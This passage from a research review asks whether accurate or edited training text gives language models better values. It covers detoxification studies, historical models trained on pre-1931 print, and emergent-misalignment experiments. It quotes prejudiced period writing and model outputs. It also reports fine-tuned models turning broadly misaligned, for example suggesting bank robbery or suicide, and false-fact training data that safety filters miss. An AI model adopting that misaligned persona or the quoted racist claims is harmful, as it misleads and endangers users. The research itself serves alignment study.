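A stereotype score is also only a rough guide to values. A model may predict "she" for a nurse because most nurses in its training text are women, without having learned to disparage women. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their tests capture only part of the problem, and that findings from BabyLMs need to be checked on larger models. The experiment gives reason to doubt that polite wording is enough to remove prejudice from training text, but it is one small study.

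### Sentences that people could not make polite

Llama's prompt was based on the assumption that a sentence can lose its toxicity and keep its meaning. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) had already found in *ParaDetox* that this is often impossible. They took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources: Reddit, Twitter and a collection of comments released by Jigsaw. They asked online workers to rewrite each sentence so that it did not sound offensive but meant the same. Other workers then checked whether the meaning had changed and whether any offence remained.

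Some toxic sentences were easy to rewrite politely. "So why would anyone believe this moron?" became "so why would anyone believe this person?", which keeps the doubt about the person's credibility and drops the insult. But nobody could rewrite "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". It has no rude word to remove, and a version that wasn't hostile to feminists would make a different claim.

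The workers produced acceptable versions of 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences, or 60%. The share was 71% for Reddit, 66% for Twitter and 44% for the Jigsaw comments. The remaining 40% included sentences that were hostile in meaning, but also some that made no sense, some that were not toxic to begin with, and some for which the workers' answers were too uncertain to use. Logacheva and colleagues do not report how many fell into each group. Hugging Face's *en non detoxified*, a collection of about 12,000 samples that workers said they could not rewrite, has no such breakdown either.

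The Jigsaw sentences were the hardest to reword, even though workers had the least swearing to remove from them. This fits the idea that hostile meaning was often the obstacle. Common swear words accounted for about 3% of the workers' edits to the Jigsaw comments, compared with more than a fifth for Reddit and Twitter.

Llama failed to produce a polite rewrite much less often than people did. Trhlik and colleagues discarded 0.42%, but it is unclear whether this is a share of the toxic sentences or of the whole text. Even if it is a share of the whole text, Llama failed on only about one toxic sentence in eight. Llama was given different sentences from the people, though, and they may have been easier. Still, if some of them resembled the one about feminists, Llama must either have kept the hostile claim in politer words or changed the meaning. Trhlik and colleagues do not report how often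 it did either.

Logacheva and colleagues show how several older programs handled "your types of examples are idiotic". One reversed the judgement, producing "your types of examples are very interesting", while a program trained on the workers' rewordings kept it, writing "Your types of examples are not good". Researchers judged the programs' output for 200 sentences and found that the first program preserved the content in 25% of cases and the second in 92.5%.

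An automated measure of similarity in meaning did not detect the first program's problem. The program's rewordings scored 0.77 on average, the same as those written by people. Current models are much better at paraphrasing, but builders who want to know whether moral judgements survive rewording should not rely on a similarity score alone.

Researchers have since had language models write the polite versions. *LLM in the Loop*, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to produce more than 8,000 pairs of hateful sentences and acceptable rewordings. Trhlik and colleagues took their approach from this work. But the sentences used for testing are often the easier ones to rewrite. The organisers of PAN's contest *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* say they tried to choose openly toxic sentences because implicit hostility is hard to remove. This is sensible for a contest, but a program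 can do well in it without being able to deal with politely expressed prejudice.

### Polite intolerance

Researchers call hostility of this kind implicit hate speech. *Latent Hatred* (2021) defines it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or conveys harmful views about it. In its collection of 22,584 tweets from American hate groups, only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contained an expletive. The collection was meant for studying implicit hate, so the figure is probably lower than for hate speech in general, but it shows that some hate groups can express hatred with little swearing.

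Rossini (2022), in *Beyond Incivility*, makes a related distinction in studying online argument. She argues that researchers worried about democracy should pay less attention to incivility and more to intolerance. She defines incivility as a matter of tone. A comment is uncivil if it has some feature, such as a vulgar word or name-calling, that somebody could remove without changing its substance. Intolerance is a matter of substance, and includes discrimination, threats and attempts to deny people their rights. One of her examples is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which someone can express politely.

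She tested the distinction on 12,330 comments about Brazilian political news from 2015, posted on Facebook and news websites. Two coders assessed incivility and intolerance separately. They rated 37.8% of the comments as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil.

These figures make it possible to estimate what rewording and deletion would do to the same comments. Suppose one builder rewords every uncivil comment perfectly, changing only its tone, and another deletes every uncivil comment:

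| | Comments left | Intolerant comments left | Share intolerant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 12,330 | About 960 | 7.8% |
| Uncivil comments reworded | 12,330 | About 960 | 7.8% |
| Uncivil comments deleted | About 7,670 | About 460 | 6.0% |

Rewording makes all the comments polite but keeps every intolerant one. Deleting rude comments removes about half of the intolerant ones, along with about 4,160 that were rude but not intolerant. The remaining text is only slightly less intolerant on average, because incivility is a weak sign of intolerance.

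Deletion also did more than rewording in the BabyLM experiment, but the numbers would differ for other text. Moderators had probably already removed some intolerant comments from the news websites, for instance, and Rossini found that intolerance was more common on Facebook, where the news organisation moderated less.

Deleting toxic sentences can also remove text worth keeping, a loss the table does not show. In Rossini's study, people were more likely to be uncivil when they gave reasons for their opinions, so a builder who deletes rude comments may lose a good deal of argument. Classifiers also make mistakes. In the ParaDetox project, a classifier selected "killing the innocent nearly born should be the very last choice" as toxic, but the workers found nothing toxic in it. Deleting everything the classifier flagged would have removed this moral opinion on a contested question.

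### Copy-editing and rephrasing

Copy editors often do what the ParaDetox workers did. If a columnist writes, "These idiots on welfare shouldn't get a vote", an editor might change it to "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote", which is almost word for word Rossini's example of intolerance. Someone comparing newspapers with comment threads may think that the newspapers express better values, when part of the difference is that an editor removed the insults.

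Editing for tone can also remove information. Some ParaDetox workers went beyond their instructions and replaced words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, apparently because they thought any sensitive subject was inappropriate. A copy editor who did the same could make a report of a killing as vague as the "officer-involved" headlines.

Model builders now apply a similar process to much more text, by having a language model rephrase web pages in the style of an encyclopedia before training. This can make a rambling page much easier to learn from. But an encyclopedic style can present the same opinion in very different ways. Suppose a forum post says, "Everyone knows the Orrins are thieving scum, and the council was right to kick them out." A language model might produce any of these:

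- "The Orrin families are known for theft, which led the council to evict them."
- "Some residents accused the Orrin families of theft and supported the council's decision to evict them."
- "The council evicted the Orrin families."

The first version is arguably worse than the post because it turns a neighbour's abuse into an apparent statement of fact and removes the crude language that might have made a reader suspicious. The second attributes the accusation, and the third leaves it out. A model that rephrases a single page can copy Wikipedia's tone, but it has no other source to check the claim against.

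The order of rephrasing and filtering also matters. A toxicity filter responds mainly to tone, so it would probably catch the original post but miss all three rephrased versions. A builder who rephrases pages before filtering them could therefore let in hostile claims that the filter would otherwise have stopped. Filtering first avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove hostile claims that were politely worded from the start.

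The BabyLM experiment comes close to testing whether rephrasing text preserves its values, but Llama reworded only single toxic sentences. A builder may rephrase whole pages, most of them harmless. Researchers could extend the experiment by training one small model on the original pages and another on encyclopedic versions of them, then comparing the two on stereotypes and on questions about how people should treat one another. They would also need readers to compare the moral judgements in a sample of the pages before and after rephrasing. Each model takes about 30 hours of processor time, so they could train each one several times.

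## Language models trained only on published text of the past

Several research teams have recently trained language models from scratch using only old publications, mostly books, newspapers and journals. Most of this text passed through a publisher or an editor, so these models can show what a model learns from largely edited text written in a period with different values from ours.

Asking a modern model to imitate the past is a poor substitute for training one on period text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue passages from books published in 1905–1914. Even when GPT-4o was given 20 examples of period prose, a program trained to date texts mostly placed its style in the 21st century. GPT-4o's moral views are probably just as modern.

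### Three models and their makers' warnings

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest of these historical models, a 13-billion-parameter model released in April 2026. The team trained talkie on 260 billion tokens from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, the web collection behind FineWeb-Edu. The twin scored higher on knowledge questions, but the gap roughly halved when the team removed questions that made no sense in 1930.

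Turning talkie into a chatbot introduced some modern influence. The team first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used one version of Anthropic's Claude to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour, so its moral views may not come only from its old text.

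TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1913, came out in June 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. For fine-tuning, they accepted only answers that used words from an old source passage, plus a few common function words.

The third project, *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), is much smaller. Kocur trained three models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The largest has 349 million parameters, and training all three cost about $104. Nearly all the text came from the Internet Archive, and 94% of the documents taken from there were issues of periodicals.

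The teams differ in how much they say about prejudice. Levine and colleagues warn in two sentences that talkie reflects the culture and values of its training text and can therefore offend users. Luo and colleagues say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce content that people now find offensive. They promise warnings and safeguards with future releases. Neither team reports how often its model produces offensive content.

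Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing. Kocur thinks removing such material from the models' output would make them less useful to historians, but he advises against offering them to the public as an interactive system without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

### Two passages on "the Jewish question"

Kocur prompted his two larger models with the words "The Jewish question in Galicia". Galicia was then a province of Austria-Hungary, and "the Jewish question" was a common name for the debate about what place Jews should have in society. Both models continued the text in the style of a newspaper column.

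The smaller model, with 107 million parameters, generated text about a Jewish tavern-keeper, a stock villain of the period's antisemitism. The text blamed him for drunkenness and declared him unfit for public office. The larger model's text read like a demographic report, discussing the language of Jewish schooling and the size of the population. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000, but three lines later gave a total of 82,000 for all Jews in the province. It then placed 30% of them in the east and 11% in the west, leaving 59% unaccounted for.

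A toxicity filter would probably catch the first passage and miss the second. A quality filter might even favour the second for its figures, percentages and calm tone. But the figures contradict one another, so a reader can tell they are wrong without checking a census. The model could also write fluent but false text on other subjects. When Kocur gave it the beginning of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated the event to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

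The evidence about values is less clear. The demographic passage contains no open insult. It treats a minority as a problem for statisticians, but this is partly due to the prompt. The passage shows that text can sound scholarly without being accurate, and nothing in it suggests good values either.

The comparison also uses only one sample from each model, and the prompt named the topic. Kocur concludes only that a prompt can elicit such writing. In another sample, the smaller model might have produced the statistics and the larger one the tavern-keeper, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are more polite.

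Kocur also collected 2,577 continuations that the largest model wrote for prompts from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. Using a word list, he found references to such groups in 320 of them, or 12.4%. He read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged three to be prejudiced. If that rate held for the rest of the 320, about 1.2% of all the continuations would be prejudiced. He read so few that the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%, and the word list may have missed some references.

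Most neutral prompts therefore produced nothing objectionable. For example, the model continued "We are informed from Warsaw that" with news of a birth, an art exhibition and a meeting of millers. As with the company filings, the rate of prejudice may be low partly because there were few occasions to express it.

Kocur also asked five modern language models to apply his written definition of prejudice to 301 continuations from an earlier version of this screening. The share judged prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%, depending on the model. The result of a study that relies on one automated judge could therefore depend heavily on which model it uses.

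### An encyclopedia entry from 1911

An old text can be wrong about facts without expressing bad values. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens collected 250 passages from early 20th-century books on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Doctors now know that it comes from a lack of vitamin B1. Someone who believed the entry might have given patients the wrong treatment, but the mistake implies no contempt for them. The researchers also found that descriptions of places outside Europe tended to turn into generalisations about race.

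One entry in the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* combines both faults. The encyclopaedia's editors recruited specialists, and its scholarship still has admirers. Thomas Athol Joyce, an ethnographer at the British Museum, wrote the general part of the entry on Black people, titled "Negro", then a standard term.

Some of his claims were factually wrong. He asserted that Black people were mentally inferior to white people, and thought it probable that the bones of their skulls joined too early and stopped the brain from growing. He admitted that he lacked evidence for this explanation, then confidently offered another, that sex dominated their thoughts after puberty. He treated the supposed inferiority as established throughout, even though his admission sounds like scholarly caution.

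Other parts of the entry expressed a moral attitude. Joyce likened Black adults to children and praised the loyalty of Black servants as one might praise a pet's. A fact-checker with modern knowledge could strike out the claims about skulls and intelligence, but couldn't correct the condescension in the same way. A reader who believed the claims about intelligence would still need the moral premise that rights depend on intelligence to conclude that Black people should have fewer rights.

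Still, the false biological claims made the condescension look reasonable, and an editor who removed those claims would have weakened the case for treating Black people as inferiors.

### Has anyone measured these models' moral views?

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, come closest. They adapted 12 questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is ___, because ___", and had both talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete them. Three of talkie's completions appear in the paper:

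- The death penalty for murder was "justifiable", because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime.
- Spanking a child who misbehaves was also "justifiable", because it prevents worse behaviour.
- Marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", because racial differences are hostile to harmony.

The first two are contested positions, while the third is much closer to an attitude that nearly everyone now condemns. Because the third is phrased as a prediction about how such marriages turn out, a reader could mistake it for an observation about family life.

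The researchers tested whether encountering such views changes how people see the past. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to guess the verdicts of one of the two models and talk to it. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those assigned to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to GPT-5.5. Some participants challenged talkie for endorsing equality in the abstract while making unequal judgements about particular groups.

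The experiment measured changes in the participants, so it provides only limited evidence about talkie. Yakura and colleagues generated many completions for each question, discarded the unclear or incoherent ones, and chose one of the rest, favoring the position that appeared most often. A reader can't tell from it whether that position appeared 51% of the time or 99%. They also used the chatbot version of talkie, which had learned partly from Claude. GPT-5.5 differs from this version in size and training as well as in the age of its text, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that the modern twin would make a closer comparison.

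*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does include the twin. It tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. In one part, a model has to prefer a genuine answer from the period to several false or anachronistic ones. On questions that required a short passage by a particular kind of writer, talkie's base version succeeded 24.9% of the time and the twin 13.6%. But the test measures fidelity to the period, so a model that gave high probability to a bigoted answer would score well if the writer had been a bigot.

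So neither study compared the moral verdicts of talkie and its twin, though doing so would not be very hard. Judging whether an answer defends slavery or killing people for their ethnicity requires much less historical knowledge than judging whether an attitude was plausible for 1914. Even experts struggled with the second task in a 2025 study by Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, and had to ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

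### Separating the era from the editing

Even that comparison would not show what editing does, because talkie's text is both older and more heavily edited than the twin's. Separating the two influences would take at least four models, trained on edited and unedited text from each period. Suppose researchers trained them and found these shares of objectionable answers (the numbers are invented):

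| | Edited text | Unedited text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1931 | 30% | 45% |
| Recent | 5% | 10% |

Editing would have helped in both periods. But somebody who compared only the old edited model with the recent unedited one would find 30% against 10%, and might conclude that editing tripled the problem. If the unedited figures were instead 20% and 3%, editing would have made things worse in both periods, and the same comparison would give 30% against 3%. Knowing only that the old edited model does worse leaves both possibilities open. (The real twin would be harder still to interpret, since FineWeb contains edited pages as well as unedited ones.)

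Unedited writing of the time was not necessarily worse than published text. Private letters may contain crude prejudice that a newspaper editor would have cut, but they may also contain the views of servants, migrants and colonised people whom publishers seldom printed. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts over-represent literate people with connections to institutions. The choice of archive narrows the sample further. Almost four fifths of Kocur's text came from one digital library in Kraków.

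The missing model would need a large collection of letters and diaries. Far fewer of these than printed books are available in digital form, so researchers would probably have to train all four models on a small amount of text, perhaps the 100 million words of a BabyLM. They would also need to match the collections for subject and transcription quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text transcribed by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people.

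A better way to test the effect of editing might be to compare authors' manuscripts with the published versions, because the period, writer and subject would stay the same. Researchers could similarly compare magazine drafts before and after fact-checking.

Modern text can also slip into the training data. Library catalogues often date every volume of a journal by the year the series began, so a journal founded before 1913 can bring in much later issues. Luo and colleagues traced one of their model's answers about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a source misdated in this way. Such volumes may also contain later attitudes, which would make the period's text look better than it was. The team says leaked values are hard to detect because researchers have to elicit particular answers and then judge them.

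The historical models can prove only a limited amount about whether accurate text expresses better values. Old science was often wrong, so prejudice in these models shows that edited text can express bad values, but not that accurate text can. Better knowledge alone clearly does not ensure good values, since modern peer reviewers approved hundreds of transplant papers that did not mention the donors' consent. But only an experiment could show how much of the prejudice in old text depends on factual mistakes. Researchers could correct the factual errors in a sample of old books, train one small model on the originals and another on the corrected versions, and compare their moral judgements.

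### The best values of their time?

Another reply is that editors can only be expected to reflect the best values of their own time. On this view, the editors of 1911 did what they could, and today's editors will pass on today's best values.

The *Britannica* entry is weak support for this view, because better views on race were already in print. W. E. B. Du Bois had published *The Souls of Black Folk*, his study of Black life in the United States, in 1903. In 1911, the same year as the entry, the anthropologist Franz Boas published *The Mind of Primitive Man*, which disputed the supposed link between race and mental ability. Boas was a leading figure in Joyce's own field, so the editors could have found a better author without foreseeing the moral opinions of a later century.

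But Boas and Du Bois also had established publishers, so a model trained on the edited record may learn from their books as well as from Joyce's entry. What it learns will depend partly on how often each view appears, and the most prestigious publications did not necessarily give the best view the most space.

In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), Du Bois recalled that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had asked him for an article on the history of Black Americans for its next full edition, published in 1929. The editors cut his references to Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. He insisted on adding a statement that credited Black loyalty and Black votes with bringing the South back into the Union and establishing public schools there. The editor called the rest of the article excellent but refused to print the statement, so Du Bois withdrew the article. If his account is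 right, the editors had a leading scholar's dissenting view and chose to leave it out.

A milder example is a question in *Chronologic* about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the growth of Western education in India. In 1882 a commission of the colonial government reported that his advocacy had decided the matter in favour of English. Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, historian and nationalist, wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had taken the lead, and that the Hindu College had existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. The two accounts differ partly over facts and partly over whose efforts deserve credit. A builder who preferred official reports to nationalist writing would give the model more text expressing the first view.

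Testing the editors of 1911 against dissenters we now admire is a little unfair. Other dissenters held much worse views than a typical editor, and editors who turned them away probably improved what people read. Editing may well have produced better values than the average of its time, though only a comparison with unedited writing could show whether it did. But an editor who favours established opinion will tend to exclude both kinds of dissenter, and a model builder who relies on today's editors can't yet know which of the excluded dissenters are right.

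## How training on true or false answers changes a model's values

Old books and modern web pages differ in much more than accuracy, so comparing models trained on them can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers can train one copy of a finished model on correct answers and another on wrong answers to the same questions, then ask both about something unrelated. The results are the best evidence so far that factual and moral reliability are linked inside language models. They show that training on false answers can badly damage a model's values, but not that training on true ones improves them.

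### Wrong advice about cars and health

This research began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned, giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ordinary wrong answers would have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

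They then gave every copy 44 unrelated prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. An automated grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, while training on any of the sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

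Much of the wrong advice was harmful as well as false, so this evidence for a link between accuracy and values is weaker than it looks. Telling people never to see a doctor, for example, could kill them. The model may therefore have learned to give harmful advice, with the falsehood making little difference. The results for mathematics count against this explanation, since a wrong sum seldom hurts anyone, but the experiment was not designed to separate falsehood from harm.

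### Learning to sound like a bad adviser

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. One feature became more active in every misaligned model. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the normal GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent.

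One proposed explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to predict what many kinds of speaker would say, including crooks and satirists. Fine-tuning it on bad car advice makes its output more like that of someone who would give such advice, and who might also recommend robbing a bank. On this account, false answers worsen a model's values because of the kind of person who would give them.

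The wrong answers could have carried hidden traces of the prompt that had asked for them. To reduce this possibility, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, using a grader that gave the model's own answers higher scores when they were inaccurate. It too became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so hidden traces are unlikely to fully explain the misalignment.

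Betley and colleagues had already found that the apparent purpose of an answer affects what a model learns from it. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined this idea in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model read the same passages twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and Nadaf recorded the difference in its internal activity. Blocking this component of the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

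However, blocking the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it had no bad behaviour to generalise. The security-course result also did not replicate in this model's written answers. Copies trained on the course version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for copies trained on the plain insecure code. The persona explanation is plausible, but the evidence that models respond to a speaker's apparent intent is mixed.

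### Wrong answers that hurt nobody

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on false answers damages a model's values even when the answers are harmless. The researchers used questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told a model to write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

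These are examples from one of the smaller models they used:

| | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | A problem whose answer is 108 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | Madrid | Correct working, but the last line gives 110 |
| Level 3 | London | Misreads one quantity and gives 324 |
| Level 5 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico | Misreads several quantities and gives 240 |

The levels are approximate, since it is hard to see why London is a more wrong answer than Madrid. But the answers at the top level are clearly stranger than those at the bottom.

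Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on each level of wrongness in each subject, and other copies on correct answers. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other three subjects. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, though they lost some after the trivia training, so they had not simply stopped working.

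This is much better evidence than wrong health advice that falsehood itself can do damage. (Cooking is a less clean case, because a wrong time or temperature could make somebody ill.)

The researchers think the damage depends on how far the answers contradict what the model already "believes". They measured belief in two ways. First, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. Second, they used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true.

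Before fine-tuning, the model gave less credence to answers that were more wrong, and training on the levels of wrongness it disbelieved most caused the most misalignment. The correlation between disbelief and misalignment was above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. Each subject provided only about five data points, so these high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Wrongness, absurdity and disbelief also increased together, so this experiment can't show which of them caused the misalignment.

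After fine-tuning, the models wrote wrong answers but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this "internal inconsistency" and suspect that it causes the misalignment. However, the multiple-choice results did not fully agree with those from the probe, which distinguished the trained falsehoods from the truth less well as the training answers became more wrong. This makes it less clear what the models believed.

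### One false fact, told in two ways

The second experiment came closer to something a developer might do, updating a model on a single fact. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already represented as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they used 120 questions, some of them only loosely related, such as a request for help planning a weekend in Paris from London. They then prepared three sets of answers:

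- **True.** The model writing the answers received an accurate account of events.
- **Instructed.** It received an instruction to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, based on a particular false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- **Immersive.** It received a coherent story in which the same false claim was true, along with its consequences.

They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training text contained only questions and answers. Copies trained on the true answers gave misaligned answers at the same rate as the original model. Both false versions could cause misalignment, but the immersive version caused less on 11 of the 12 facts. On the remaining fact, about mitochondria, the two versions caused the same amount of misalignment on one of the two sets of test questions.

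Misalignment also tended to be greater when more of the original belief survived. For example, a copy that said Britain had stayed in the EU, but whose internal activity still favoured the truth, tended to be more misaligned than one that had adopted the false story. Across the facts, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment for the instructed version was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other.

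If inconsistency is the cause, a more convincing falsehood harms the model's values less, even though it leaves the model more mistaken about the facts. That would count against the view that factual and moral reliability rise and fall together.

Another possible explanation is that an instruction to answer incorrectly leaves traces in how a model writes, even when the false claim is the same. A simple word-counting program told the two false versions apart with 89.3% accuracy, though it did much worse on a fact it had not seen before. The instructed answers also scored higher on an internal measure associated with sycophancy. The immersive version may have done less damage partly because it came from a model that had not been told to answer incorrectly.

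### Could a filter catch the false answers?

Filters for harmful content missed almost all of the false-fact data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset the researchers screened, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. The two filters flagged between 76% and 99% of each dataset of bad medical or risky financial advice. Llama Guard also flagged nearly half of the prudent financial advice, which suggests that it responds partly to the topic, as many quality filters do.

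Filters for offensive or dangerous content miss a wrong statement about an old referendum because it contains nothing harmful, but a competent fact-checker would reject it at once. So in this setting, checking answers for accuracy protects a model's conduct better than filtering them for harmful content. This supports the view that accuracy matters for values.

### Are subtle errors worse than obvious ones?

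The findings of the two main studies seem to conflict on which errors cause more misalignment. Wang and colleagues found slightly more after training on subtly wrong answers than on obviously wrong ones, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found far more after training on the most blatant errors.

Part of the difference may come from scoring. Wang and colleagues treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples before calculating the misalignment score. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give absurd answers, so some of their bad behaviour may not have been counted.

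The studies also used "subtle" to mean different things. In the later study, a solution at the lowest level could be correct except for a slip in the final line. In the earlier one, a subtly wrong answer was still wrong advice, but had more technical detail and no cartoonish claims. It might fool a patient but not GPT-4o, which had written it when asked for a wrong answer. If the model's disbelief is what matters, both kinds of answer in the earlier study could be near the top of the later study's scale, and a small difference between them would be unsurprising.

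Neither study tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by measuring how strongly GPT-4o disbelieved the advice in the earlier study, and then grading both sets of models by the same rules.

### What the correct answers did

To infer good values from accurate text, we need evidence that training on false answers makes a model's values worse and that training on true answers makes them better, or at least better than training on other text of the same kind would. In both studies, training on correct answers left an ordinary model's values roughly unchanged.

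This is partly because a model that almost never gives a misaligned answer has little room to improve on the same test. Wang and colleagues had two models with more room to improve.

One was an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these recommended suicide to someone with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on the good datasets reduced its misalignment score or left it about the same, but fine-tuning on harmless text by human writers sometimes raised the score to as much as three times the original level.

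The other was the copy damaged by insecure code. After training on only 120 examples of secure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training it on 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. So correct answers can repair a model even when they are about a different subject.

But GPT-4o had written these correct answers before the damage, in its usual careful style. Training on them may have restored its earlier behaviour because they matched that style, rather than because they were true. Training on text in the same style that makes no factual claims, such as polite help with arranging a party, would help test this.

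The results also leave open whether an answer's truth or the model's belief in it matters more. The following table shows which cases Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested, based on whether the original model already represented an answer as true.

| | Model already believed it | Model disbelieved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | Misalignment stayed at its starting rate | Not tested |
| False answer | Not tested directly, but less disbelieved errors did less damage | Misalignment rose |

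In the single-fact experiment, the model already believed every true answer and disbelieved every false one. The experiment didn't test true answers that the model disbelieved, which would be very informative. The researchers point out that a model can't tell a correct update from a falsehood if the update contradicts what it learned earlier. If training on answers a model disbelieves is what causes misalignment, training on surprising truths could cause it too. For example, a model trained only on text up to 1930 might behave worse after fine-tuning on modern physics.

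That is only a prediction, but existing material could be used to test something close to it. The researchers started with 20 facts and set aside those the model did not already believe, all of which were about events after its training text ended. Training on the true outcomes of those events would show whether accuracy protects a model when the truth contradicts its expectations.

### Honest mistakes and pretraining

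In nearly all of these experiments, a model wrote the wrong answers on request. Most errors in ordinary text are honest mistakes, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence about those too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's low-quality answers to mathematics questions, on insecure functions from real software, and, for comparison, on several sets of good human answers and code.

Some of these models became misaligned, but they also became incoherent. The bad human data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than the good, and the "toxic persona" feature was not very active. Among the models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whatever the dataset. The researchers caution that more clearly malicious human text might still cause broad misalignment.

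Fact-checking training text removes far more honest mistakes, such as a wrong date that a journalist copied from unreliable notes, than deliberate lies. If honest mistakes have little effect on a model's conduct, removing them will make the model better informed but do little to improve its values. Removing deliberate falsehoods, such as fraudulent company filings, would improve its values more, but they are harder to detect.

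Wrong answers also do less damage when they are a small part of the training set. With 6,000 answers, health advice caused misalignment only once about a quarter of the answers were wrong, and code only once about three quarters were. The "toxic persona" feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were wrong, so wrong answers may affect the model before the ordinary tests detect it.

These figures may not apply to pretraining. At the start of pretraining, a model has no established beliefs for a false statement to contradict. It also learns to predict millions of different writers, so a page by a liar can teach it how liars write without making it answer like one. In fine-tuning, all the wrong answers come from the assistant, the one speaker whose behaviour the developer is trying to shape. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they trained only small additions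 to their models, a method called LoRA. Developers who want pretraining to improve a model's conduct have better evidence for adding text about good conduct, as Tice and colleagues did, than for removing factual errors.

### Truthfulness and political opinion

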